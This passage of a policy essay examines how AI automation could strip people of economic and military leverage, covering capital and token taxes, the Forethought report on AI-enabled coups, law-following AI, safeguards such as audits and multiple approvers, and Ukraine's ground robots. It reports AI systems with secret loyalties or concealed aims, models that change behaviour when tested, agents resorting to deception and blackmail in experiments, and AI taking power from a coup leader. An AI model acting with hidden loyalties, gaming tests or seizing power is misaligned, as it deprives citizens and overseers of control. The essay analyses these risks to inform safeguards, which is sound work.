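Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. Trammell and Patel would redistribute capital itself, through high taxes on large fortunes and subsidies for small inheritances, perhaps with a grant to every newborn. A commenter on Laine's essay sees the Trump Accounts, which give American newborns $1,000 to invest, as a small step in this direction.

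Ownership seems more secure than welfare because people have a legal right to what they own, but that right depends on courts and police to enforce it. Leicht asks what would stop a government from taking the computing power of people who had no other leverage. Ordinary people would be somewhat safer with the same shares as judges, generals and rich families than with a separate public fund, because those groups would also have reason to fear a seizure.

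People could also lose their share of capital without anyone seizing it. People in need may sell theirs, and Trammell and Patel consider limiting how fast anyone can spend their capital. New companies may stay private, so a fund of public shares would miss much of the growth. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that humans would not stay in control by default even if they owned all the capital at the start. The *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author finds this convincing because new kinds of capital would appear quickly, and AI systems would know better than people which ones were worth owning.

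### Taxing AI

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the tokens (fragments of text) that a language model reads and writes. A 10% tax would add 10 cents to tokens that cost $1. The cloud companies that run the models would check the number of tokens and report the tax due. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, so countries that import AI services would also get revenue.

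The tax would apply only to final customers, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its accounts department with AI would therefore pay no tax on the tokens it used, even though this kind of use removes wages and the taxes on them. The proposal is also meant for a period when people are still the main consumers.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Once the tax exists, a government has a strong reason to keep collecting it, because it needs the money, but much less reason to keep passing the money on. A token tax that gives citizens no firm claim on the proceeds could speed up the intelligence curse by giving the state an income that does not depend on its people's work.

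Broader taxes on capital are vulnerable to competition between countries. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, the investor can double the holding in the other country in about ten years by putting all new investment there. If capital earns 100%, this takes a year at most. Trammell and Patel conclude that an effective tax would need international agreement, but a country that refused to join might attract so much capital that the others could no longer pressure it.

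### Bargaining while workers are needed

*Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes using workers' present strength to change the law. Employers would have to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it, and workers would get seats on company boards. A levy would finance a fund that people could use for training, legal help or union membership, even after changing jobs.

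These rights would help during the transition, but people would lose most of them along with their jobs. A company with no staff has nobody to consult and no workers to put on its board. Unions might do better to trade their cooperation now for something that outlasts the job, such as shares in the company. The company could not take the shares back by dismissing the staff, though they would still need legal protection.

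Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, prefers to keep people employed. He would use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, and he argues that workers can demand better pay when jobs are plentiful. How much leverage these jobs gave workers would depend on whether machines could do them. A strike by caregivers would matter if machines couldn't replace them, but a government that kept the jobs mainly to hand out money could end them as easily as it could end a welfare payment.

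### Slowing down

Leicht proposes keeping automation from moving faster than institutions can adapt. He would give companies incentives to keep people in vital roles where AI is still weak, and would require human involvement only where it adds something. He opposes a general halt to AI research because he values what AI could do for people's welfare and because foreign competition would make a halt hard to sustain.

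Laine urges people to lock in the state's goodwill while they still have leverage, and a slower pace would give them more time to do so. In Restrepo's formula, limiting the growth of computing power would also stop the labour share from falling, as long as better software did not reduce the computing power needed to replace a worker. Smith's limit on data centres could have a similar effect.

But a limit on growth would become more expensive to keep. In the invented economy, a one-year pause costs 20 at the start, a third of the wage bill. After ten years it costs 124, twice the wage bill, and workers would have far less power to insist on it.

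## A seizure of power with robot soldiers

If machines did most of the work, people's main remaining protection would be that rulers still needed human soldiers and police. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what could happen once rulers no longer need them. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power illegitimately, using AI instead of human supporters. Davidson and his co-authors think a single person could do this, even in an established democracy.

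### What a coup needs today

A coup can succeed with very few soldiers. The political scientist Erica De Bruin, whom the report cites, counts about 150 soldiers in Gabon in the early 1960s, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and only ten in Ghana in 1981. These coups succeeded because the rest of the army stayed out. Commanders may stay out because they fear bloodshed, because someone has threatened them, or because they cannot tell what is happening until it is over.

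Plotters therefore need a small force that will act, and they must keep every larger force from opposing it. Both are difficult in mature democracies, where most soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so an officer who hears of a plot has good reason to expect it to fail.

A robot force would give whoever controlled it the soldiers for a coup. The coup's success would still depend on who controlled the rest of the armed forces.

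### Three ways AI could help

The report assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems, together with robots that can fully replace soldiers. Such AI could make a coup easier in three ways.

A leader could have machines that put his orders above everything else, a trait the report calls singular loyalty. Today even a dictator has to keep the support of generals, officials and workers, any of whom may change their minds. AI systems could replace them all, including the people who helped with the coup. Anyone who foresaw this would have a good reason to refuse to help.

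AI systems could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the army or government that uses them while working for someone else. The Forethought researchers think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, although an official, an employee or a foreign state might also try to create such a loyalty. AI models with hidden purposes already exist as laboratory demonstrations, but they are crude and easy to discover. The worry is that later systems will be much better at deception and that companies will have few human staff left to notice. Copies of one compromised system could also fill a whole organisation without the one-by-one recruitment that a human spy ring needs.

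Finally, a few people could have much stronger AI than everyone else. AI companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. This gives them little advantage when progress is slow, but Davidson sees a 40% chance that progress will speed up enormously once AI takes over AI research. In that case, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months. A company three months ahead of its rivals could then have a lead worth more than two years of progress.

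The number of leading AI companies may fall as models become more expensive to train, or because a government merges them for security reasons. It could also rise, since more than twenty groups have trained costly models since 2020, and others can often match a leading model cheaply a year or two later. Inside each company, fewer people may have access to the newest models as AI replaces the researchers who now use them.

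The report describes four routes to a coup with military AI:

| Route | Who could use it | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Robots obey one person even when the order is illegal | Head of state or senior officer | Many robots in the state's own forces |
| Robots have a secret loyalty | Most likely the head of an AI company | Many robots in the state's own forces |
| Someone hacks the robots | Anyone with far better hacking AI than the defenders | Many robots in the state's own forces |
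| Someone secretly builds a private robot force | Head of state, senior officer or company head | AI that can design and make weapons with hardly any human workers |

Hacking looks more plausible than it did when the report came out in April 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that his company's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the best models posed very real risks to cybersecurity. Taking control of many kinds of weapon at once is still much harder than breaking into one network. The Forethought researchers think it could become feasible if the same AI had designed most of the weapons and reused the same software, with the same flaws.

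### The law and the commander-in-chief

In the report's military example, tension is rising between two powerful countries. Officials in one of them rush to replace soldiers with AI-controlled robots because they fear falling behind. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, since he is the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out some of his orders even when those orders are illegal and could help him stage a coup.

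A seizure of power with robot soldiers doesn't require anyone to be planning a coup when the robots arrive. It is normal for a commander-in-chief to want obedient forces and for officials to want to deploy robots quickly. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes an "AI-first" approach at the US Department of Defense and a concern that America must "catch up" as China advances. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, warns in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that as governments commit to buying autonomous weapons, human control becomes harder to secure later.

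More time alone would not settle the conflict. Military AI now follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for staying within the law. To stop a coup, robots would sometimes have to refuse an order that their commander insisted was legal. Generals have good reason to dislike this, because a force that disputed its orders might lose a war.

The law may also be unclear when the order comes. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that Yoon Suk Yeol had done so unlawfully. A leader could have a very capable AI adviser search for the legal argument most likely to make the robots comply. Robots that followed the exact wording of the law might accept a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

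### Too few fingers on the button

Amodei had raised a similar concern in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human choosing each one, and Amodei feared that they would leave too few "fingers on the button". He meant that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) describes his worry as one leader controlling 10 million drones. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings.

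How dangerous such an army would be depends largely on how many drones each person can control:

operators needed = number of drones ÷ drones per operator

DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, reports that single operators already run hundreds of coordinated drones. If each operator ran 500, a force of 10 million drones would need 20,000 operators, more than the 15,000 soldiers Xu Qinxian refused to lead into Beijing. If each ran 100,000, the force would need only 100 operators, few enough for a ruler to choose each one personally.

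Amodei thinks these weapons have legitimate uses in defending a democracy, and his later essay mentions defence against an attack like Russia's on Ukraine. He wants democracies to develop them, but very cautiously, and SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his call for "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone". But a force strong enough to stop an invasion could also be used to seize the capital it was built to defend, so his position depends on who can give it orders and under what rules.

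His company, Anthropic, also has an interest in the matter. The Decoder reports that it has a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and that critics accuse it of stirring up fear to limit competition. Forethought does not sell AI and had described much the same danger nine months earlier, so the argument does not depend on trusting Anthropic.

### Who could still stop a coup

Governments have long kept several armed services partly so that no single one can seize power. If the army were the only service with robots, a plotter would still face human police and the other services, but they might not resist. During coups in Ghana and Dahomey, people who could not tell what was happening stood aside for a few dozen soldiers or fewer. Police and soldiers facing machines they could not hope to defeat would have more reason to stand aside. Rival services would be a better check if each had its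 own robots under separate command. Even then, a head of state who could not make all the robots attack might be able to order most of them to do nothing.

Foreign powers sometimes reverse coups. French troops put Gabon's president back in office within two days of the coup by those 150 soldiers. No country could easily do the same in the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and the strongest AI. The Forethought researchers fear that someone who took over the country with the best AI could go on to dominate all the others. A foreign threat might discourage a coup by making it seem dangerous to divide the army, but in the military example the same threat leads the military to put the robots into service too early.

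Robots also need people to repair, charge and arm them, at least for now. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay on unmanned war, warns against using unmanned weapons to justify deep cuts in troop numbers. Mechanics who opposed a coup could refuse to work, but robots that were already charged and armed could occupy a parliament for a night without them. The mechanics would have more leverage over the new ruler in the following weeks, when the robots began to break down. They would lose that leverage once other machines could do the repairs.

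Robots might even be harder to misuse than soldiers. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that societies will always contain bad people, but people decide how to build AI systems and need not build bad ones. Nobody could bribe a robot or threaten its family. Thousands of soldiers obeyed orders to suppress the protests in Beijing in 1989, and robots that reliably refused to fire on unarmed people would have protected the protesters better than those soldiers' consciences did.

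Robots that run the same software would fail together. Suppose careful testing leaves a 5% chance that the software would obey an order to seize parliament. If every robot runs it, there is a 5% chance that the entire force obeys. In a human army where 5% of the units would obey, the other 95% could stop them. They might stand aside instead, as others did in Ghana, but at least someone would be able to resist.

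### If the machines took power for themselves

AI systems could seize power for themselves only if they had aims that their makers did not intend. A person could use them to stage a coup without any such failure, because they would only have to do what that person wanted.

The two could also happen together if someone staged a coup with AI systems that had concealed aims of their own. The Forethought researchers think the coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power from the new ruler. A commenter on the online post *AI-enabled coups* argues that any attempted coup would make it much easier for the AI to take power, since the plotter would have to trust it to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI handed over the country as instructed, that would be some evidence that its makers had succeeded in controlling it.

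Safeguards against an AI takeover can weaken safeguards against a human coup, and vice versa. People worried about a takeover generally want machines that humans can always correct or switch off, while people worried about coups want machines that sometimes refuse their commander. The Forethought researchers suggest giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. But whoever held that switch could also disable robots that would otherwise resist a coup.

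The conflict is less severe if refusing just means doing nothing. Robots that decline to fire gain no power over anyone, whereas robots that attack their own commander to save the constitution would be making a political decision by themselves. But a small force can take over when every other force does nothing, so refusal is enough only if nearly all the robots refuse. Otherwise, a person must have the authority to send other forces against the plotters.

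### Machines that put the law first

Governments could settle the conflict in the military example by requiring the robots to put the law above the leader. O'Keefe and colleagues propose this for all AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer as a human expert would) in powerful government roles. Such agents would serve the people they work for only within the law and refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

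*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) illustrates the danger with an example from US Supreme Court justice Sonia Sotomayor, in which a president orders the elite navy unit SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Whether or not a court could punish the president, the unit's members would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison for obeying. An AI henchman would obey the law only to keep its boss out of trouble.

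AI can also remove a legal protection without anyone repealing a law. In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by secretly stopping the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden even if the state is immune. If an AI system running the prison does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person.

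AI systems can now read statutes and reason about them, without programmers translating each law into computer code as legal scholars once expected. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights. Congress could enforce this by refusing to fund government AI that hasn't passed a test of whether it follows the law. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to develop the proposal, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

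Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal part of the plan workable, since Spain and Britain already have investment funds that bear legal duties without being legal persons. But nobody has a way to guarantee how an AI agent will behave. Some models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so passing a test may not show how a model will act after release. Agents in Anthropic's experiments resorted to deception and blackmail, often despite explicit prohibitions. Hernandez Delgado therefore wants developers to keep monitoring AI systems after release and to restrict what the systems can do.

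She also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may exploit loopholes, while one that follows the spirit has to work out what each law is for. That involves the same disputed moral judgements that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid by relying on law.

Someone also has to decide what the law means in disputed cases, and the Forethought researchers see a danger in each obvious choice. Robots could follow the intentions of the people who wrote their rules, but that would give those people enormous power. They could defer to a court or committee, but its members could then use the robots to stage a coup. Or they could judge for themselves, but they might accept a loophole nobody had foreseen. The researchers' best suggestion is to test the rules beforehand on as many cases as possible, including absurd ones.

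In the United States, a president might claim that the Constitution lets him interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments against this, but they want airtight ones because the Supreme Court has been sympathetic to broad claims of presidential power. A leader who controlled the legislature could also change the law first and then use robots that faithfully followed it.

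### Keeping robots out of domestic politics

A narrower rule would be easier to apply. Amodei proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police. The Forethought researchers more tentatively suggest using such weapons only abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, and leaving any rebellion to human soldiers.

A rule that robots may never act against citizens would preserve an important part of people's military relevance, because a ruler would still need human soldiers to use force against citizens, and those soldiers could refuse. It would also spare the robots much of the legal reasoning, such as deciding whether martial law was valid. But a leader might get around the rule by describing protesters as foreign agents if the robots could not tell the difference. The rule would also protect human soldiers from robots only if it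 covered soldiers as well as civilians.

Amodei also wants autonomous weapons to respond to courts and legislation, perhaps by giving judges or a legal review panel an off-switch. The switch would have to work without the leader's help, since a leader staging a coup could ignore an ordinary court order. Foreign hackers could also target the switch to disarm the country.

### Several commanders and several suppliers

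The Forethought researchers describe two ways to keep any one person from commanding enough robots to stage a coup alone. Junior officers could each command a small group of robots, so that a general could move a large force only through human subordinates. Alternatively, the robots could act as one large force but need approval from several officials, with more approvals required for bigger decisions and perhaps a veto for a court.

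DroneXL predicted in March 2026 that within six months a Western government would propose a limit on the number of drones per operator, though it did not expect the limit to be binding. Such a limit would keep more people involved, but their ability to stop a coup would depend on how independent they were.

Suppose that five officials must all approve an order, and that each has a 30% chance of refusing an illegal one, whatever the others do:

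chance that an illegal order gets through = 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

If the leader appoints five loyal officials who each have only a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all five comply is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It would take 35 such officials to give the same protection as the original five. Who appoints the officials therefore matters more than a modest increase in their number. Officials appointed by different institutions, such as the legislature and the courts, would be a better safeguard than a larger group chosen by the leader.

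Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that people who supervise autonomous weapons end up rubber-stamping the machine's decisions, because they trust it and have too little time to think. That may well happen in a battle between machines. Rubber-stamping is less of a problem when robots are ordered to surround a parliament, because they could wait an hour for approval without endangering the country.

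Buying robots from several suppliers protects mainly against secret loyalties. If three companies each supply a third of the robots, one dishonest company cannot control them all. But a third of a modern army is still far more than the 60 soldiers who took Dahomey, so someone has to be ready to use the other two thirds against it. The suppliers would also need to use AI from different developers, since otherwise one compromised AI system could affect every supplier's robots. Having several suppliers would not help if the government told them all to build robots that obeyed the president above the law.

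### Audits and shared access

An audit for secret loyalties checks whether an AI system has hidden aims. The auditors would need access to the system's internal workings and training data. They might also need AI about as capable as the developer's own, which could be impossible to get if one company were far ahead of the rest. Audits also have to begin early, because an army that examined only the finished robots might miss a problem in the AI that helped design them.

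The Forethought researchers also want several independent groups to look for situations in which a system would help with a coup. These tests could reveal secret loyalties and conflicting rules like those in the military example. But some harmful uses would be hard to spot, because planning a coup can resemble ordinary political work, and finding a security flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. The researchers therefore want companies to keep records and review patterns of use over time.

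Sharing capable AI widely would stop a small group from having an overwhelming advantage. The researchers propose releasing general abilities such as strategy to the public where possible. Hacking and weapons design abilities are too dangerous to release publicly, so access would go to a range of people who could check one another, including company staff, auditors and legislators from different parties. Where even that was too risky, those people could at least see records of how others used the AI.

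Giving more people access to the AI raises the risk that someone will leak or misuse it. A government worried about foreign spies could sincerely argue for restricting access to a few officials, who would then have the advantage that makes a coup easier. Sharing access between a few independent institutions seems safer than either extreme, but only if they also have enough computing power to use the AI.

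Amodei would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government access to AI at least as capable as the government's. He thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and he wants AI companies to divide power internally more than ordinary businesses do. Anthropic has an independent trust that is supposed to hold it to its mission. Until someone tries to defy such a body, it is hard to know whether it could restrain a chief executive who had the company's strongest AI.

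### Why leaders might agree to limits

Most of these safeguards restrict the people who would have to introduce them. The Forethought researchers think powerful people might agree to them anyway if they decided behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing rules without knowing what position one will hold under them. A president, a general and a company head may each hope to control the strongest AI one day, but none can be sure of doing so, and whoever does could ruin the others.

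Suppose that ten rivals each have 10 units of power. With safeguards they all keep their 10. Without safeguards, one of them takes all 100 and the rest get nothing. A rival with a one-in-ten chance of winning can expect 10 units on average either way, so the argument depends on people preferring a secure share to a gamble. Most people probably would, since a loser could end up in prison and a winner could not enjoy ten times as much power ten times as much. One simple way to represent this is to value power by its square root:

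value with safeguards = √10 ≈ 3.2

value without safeguards = p × √100 = 10p

Here p is a rival's chance of winning. When each of the ten rivals has a one-in-ten chance, the gamble is worth only 1, so all of them support the safeguards. A rival whose chance rises above about 32% does better by opposing them. The numbers are invented, but they show why agreement would be easier before anyone has a clear lead. A leader who cared much more about power than about safety would take the gamble at lower odds, and might never have agreed to the safeguards.

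### Why a determined leader could remove them

The Forethought researchers concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. In another of their examples, a popular president replaces officials with AI systems that put his instructions first and only minimally check whether they are legal. The press objects and officials resign, but he goes ahead, and the courts allow it under pressure.

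They still expect safeguards to help. Some safeguards, such as legislative oversight or terms of service that an AI company enforces technically, can't be removed by a leader alone. Others would be harder to remove if they had a convincing justification and did not slow people's work much. Some leaders might never consider a coup unless they saw an easy opportunity.

The point about opportunity is persuasive because the head of state in the military example did not need to be planning a coup when he asked for obedient robots. Clear rules from the start could leave such a person with no opportunity to exploit. The rules would mostly just delay someone already determined to seize power, and an AI company's terms of service might not delay a government for long if it could take over the company or find another supplier.

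Removing a safeguard has usually required other people's help. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Richard Nixon. A third official dismissed him, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency. Retraining a robot force to ignore the law would also require engineers, any of whom could refuse or warn the public. Amodei writes that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies. If it also takes over training and checking new systems, a leader might need very few engineers by the time a robot force exists.

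## Ukraine's ground robots

No country has a robot force that could take over a capital. The war between Russia and Ukraine is the best evidence so far of how much of a soldier's work machines can do. Both armies use ground robots, most of which look like flatbed trolleys on tracks. A human operator usually steers them remotely. Ukraine's robots have taken over much of the carrying near the front, but only a very small part of the fighting.

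Ukraine turned to robots partly because it was short of soldiers. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that front-line units often had only 50 to 60% of their intended strength, and that in some sectors at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in January that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and around 2 million men were evading mobilisation.

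Withholding military service is a form of leverage, although these men presumably did it to stay alive rather than to win concessions. Their refusal also gave the government a reason to replace soldiers with machines, much as a strike gives an employer a reason to automate. Ukraine would probably have built the robots anyway, because aerial drones have made it very dangerous for people to move near the front.

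### From toy cars to an assault by 28 robots

Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade tried using remote-controlled toy cars to deliver explosives in 2022 but gave up because aerial drones worked better. According to *The Evolution of Ground Drones* (Hill, 2026), the brigade returned to the idea in spring 2024, when Russian drones that nobody could jam were destroying its supply vehicles. Its robots were carrying supplies by that summer and evacuated their first casualty in the autumn.

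In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and aerial drones. The robots watched the enemy, cleared mines and fired machine guns. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, calls the attack Ukraine's first fully robotised operation. The retired Australian general Mick Ryan (2026), in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, points out that the attack was not fully autonomous, since the vehicles needed human operators.

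Ukraine's Third Army Corps announced a company of assault robots called NC13 on 2 September 2025. The corps said its robots had already stormed positions, laid mines and captured enemy soldiers, according to NV's *Third Army Corps forms assault robot company* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine put armed robot on Russian-held ground* (2026) reports that in April 2026, for the first time, Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position using only aerial drones and ground robots.

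In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a robot armed with a machine gun on the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of Black Sea coast. Ukraine had sent commandos to raid the same place two years earlier. The 123rd Territorial Defence Brigade announced the landing on 13 July and called it the first known combat mission of its type, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'A new era of war begins'* (2026). The robot fired on targets after landing, but *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes the raid's outcome as unclear.

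Robots also took part in a larger offensive, Operation Vivaldi, which Ukraine revealed in September 2026. The offensive won back dozens of square miles around the town of Lyman in the Donetsk region. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) describes robots breaking into Russian lines and disrupting the defences so that infantry could follow. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the offensive succeeded because Ukraine had first countered the Russian drones. Zoria's *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (2026) reports that Ukrainian armoured vehicles reached heavy fortifications without coming under drone attack.

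In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported that 28 armed robots from the Third Army Corps had attacked near Lyman. Two had automatic grenade launchers, 18 had two anti-tank weapons each, and eight were built to blow themselves up. According to 24 Канал's *Тривожний дзвіночок* (2026), the Russian channels said that reconnaissance had spotted the robots and that drones had then stopped them by crashing into them or dropping bombs. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, writes that the Russian drones won this time but the next 28 robots might get through.

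The channels have an interest in reporting a victory, and Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* treats the numbers as unconfirmed. But the channels also called the attack a worrying sign, so they are less likely to have invented it. If the account is right, ground robots without protection from the air are easy targets for much cheaper machines.

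### How many missions, and what for

Ukraine's defence ministry publishes the number of missions its ground robots complete each month. The figures up to August come from *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, an article by the government-run outlet UNITED24 Media. The October figure comes from Farrell (2026), *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*.

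| Month in 2026 | Missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| April | 11,028 |
| June | 16,664 |
| August | 25,143 |
| October | 31,398 |

The total for the year had passed 100,000 missions by 20 August. In October, robots completed an average of one mission about every 85 seconds. Growth slowed from 51% between June and August to 25% between August and October.

Units earn points for each successful mission they log and can spend them on equipment in an online marketplace. The points encourage units to send robots and to record every trip they can, so some of the increase may come from better record-keeping.

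Most of these missions are supply runs. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a whole battalion of ground robots, about 19 of every 20 tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat. If the rest of the army used its robots in the same way, the October figure would include:

2% × 31,398 ≈ 630 combat missions

That is about 20 a day along a front of 1,200 kilometres. The true number is probably lower, because the 3rd Assault Brigade is one of the leaders in using robots to fight. By September, Ukraine had carried out only dozens of assaults using robots with gun turrets, according to UNITED24 Media.

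Robots have taken over far more of the carrying. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026, and the brigade says robots now evacuate all its dead and wounded. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots handle up to 90% of deliveries. Bidochko concludes that the robots mainly replace labour and do little to make the army deadlier.

This still reduces the army's need for soldiers, since carrying supplies used to take many people, some of whom were killed. Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, told Reuters that infantry now does only 10% of the tasks it did before aerial drones became a constant threat. His corps, one of Ukraine's best, aims to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*.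 Many of those troops might still be needed to operate and repair the machines.

### How a mission works

Lorries bring ammunition, food, water and batteries to a distribution point behind the front. Soldiers used to take these supplies forward by pickup, then by motorcycle or all-terrain vehicle, and finally on foot. Some have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. A robot can cover the last and most dangerous part of the route, and may bring a wounded soldier back.

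The operator drives the robot by watching video. Khartiia's first robots had no cameras, so an aerial drone flew above each one and the operator steered using the drone's video. Operators controlled those robots with radio signals, which hills could block and the enemy could jam. Many operators now use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which is more reliable and harder to jam.

Armed missions usually combine ground robots with aerial drones. In one attack near Dobropillya, operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns to kill five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. Reuters reporters in a command centre in the Kharkiv region watched NC13's operators use handheld controllers to fire a robot's machine gun at a line of trees. In another mission, the unit blew up a bridge after using a robot to pull a trailer with three bombs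 onto it.

The operators rely on mechanics, who prepare four-wheeled robots called Hyenas in one of NC13's workshops. Each Hyena carries 20 kilograms of explosives on a one-way trip towards a Russian dugout. The Third Army Corps has workshops like this because robots need constant repair and soldiers keep changing the designs. One experimental model has a fire hose, and another has a rack for rocket launchers.

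Ukraine loses many robots to mines, drones, gunfire, rough ground and dropped signals. One soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed the first six robots sent to rescue him, and the seventh brought him back after a 64-kilometre trip. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to fetch a casualty from about 12 kilometres away. A drone hit the robot and the operator briefly lost contact, but the wounded soldier survived.

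The ministry's totals do not give a loss rate, because units log only successful missions. A rough calculation suggests how high the rate could be. Suppose that one trip in ten fails and costs a robot:

trips needed for 31,398 successes = 31,398 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 34,900

robots lost = 34,900 − 31,398 ≈ 3,500 a month

Ukraine has several thousand ground robots, so it would have to replace a large part of its fleet every month. Even if it is building them by the tens of thousands, as Axe estimates, production might not keep up with much heavier losses. The average loss rate is therefore probably well below that of the rescue in which six robots were lost.

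Russia depends on ground robots too. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, although its general staff counts only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The first figure may include robots that were only damaged. Ukraine also says the losses are forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. If so, an army that uses robots still needs people in reserve for when the robots run out.

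### Remote control and autonomy

News reports often describe an attack as "fully robotic" when no soldiers were at the scene, even if people made the decisions remotely. At Lyptsi and Dobropillya, people watched video and controlled the robots.

A robot can be autonomous in driving, in choosing targets, or in both. Autonomous driving is difficult because shells and vehicles have churned up much of the ground. Sensors are becoming cheaper, but even drones with the latest machine vision struggle to cross this terrain. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research centre, told Noone that he expects Ukraine to solve the problem on a large scale, though it may take time.

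A robot could choose targets on its own even if it could not find its way through mud. The robot that landed on the Kinburn Spit had a remotely operated gun with an AI-assisted targeting system. Such a system might track a target for the operator without choosing one. If it also chose targets and fired on its own, the robot would be an autonomous weapon even if a person drove it. That change might need only new software, so it is hard to tell from a robot's appearance how much human control remains.

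Jamming gives both armies a reason to make their robots autonomous, because an autonomous robot can keep working when a remote-controlled one would lose its connection. According to Tollast, Russia is working with China to find cheaper ways of blocking Starlink. An army could therefore remove the operators to protect its robots from jamming, and unintentionally remove the people who might have refused an order.

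Dependence on Starlink also gives a private company power over both armies. In February 2026 Starlink blocked the Russian military's use of its terminals, which gave Ukraine an advantage. A company that can disconnect a robot force could help stop a coup, or help carry one out by disconnecting everyone else's robots, and ordinary people would have no direct say in either decision.

### The people behind each robot

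There is no good figure for how many people it takes to run each robot. The website MilitaryLand (2025) lists NC13 as a company, a type of unit with 80 to 250 people. If one company of that size had run the whole 28-robot attack near Lyman:

people per robot = 80 ÷ 28 to 250 ÷ 28 ≈ 3 to 9

This is only an illustration, because the reports do not identify the units that took part and a company may keep many more robots than it uses in one attack. It also leaves out the pilots of the aerial drones and the people who build the robots.

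At three people per robot, a force of 15,000 robots would need 45,000 people. Aerial drones that fly in coordinated groups need far fewer people each. A ground robot takes more attention because it can get stuck, run into a ditch or need someone to load it. If software took over the driving, the number of operators could fall quickly, but the robots would still need mechanics.

Ukraine's crews are also spread across the army, with a company or battalion of ground robots in almost every brigade. Units can use their points to choose equipment, and officers in the Third Army Corps say that the robots let junior officers make more of their own decisions. This arrangement resembles Forethought's proposal to divide command of the robots among junior officers. Ukraine adopted it for military reasons, and a government that preferred central control could organise its robots differently.

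The crews might have more leverage per person than the infantry they replace if an army cannot quickly train others to do their work. But NC13's 23-year-old deputy commander used to be a bartender, which suggests that an army does not have to recruit experienced engineers as crew.

### Plans for humanoid soldiers

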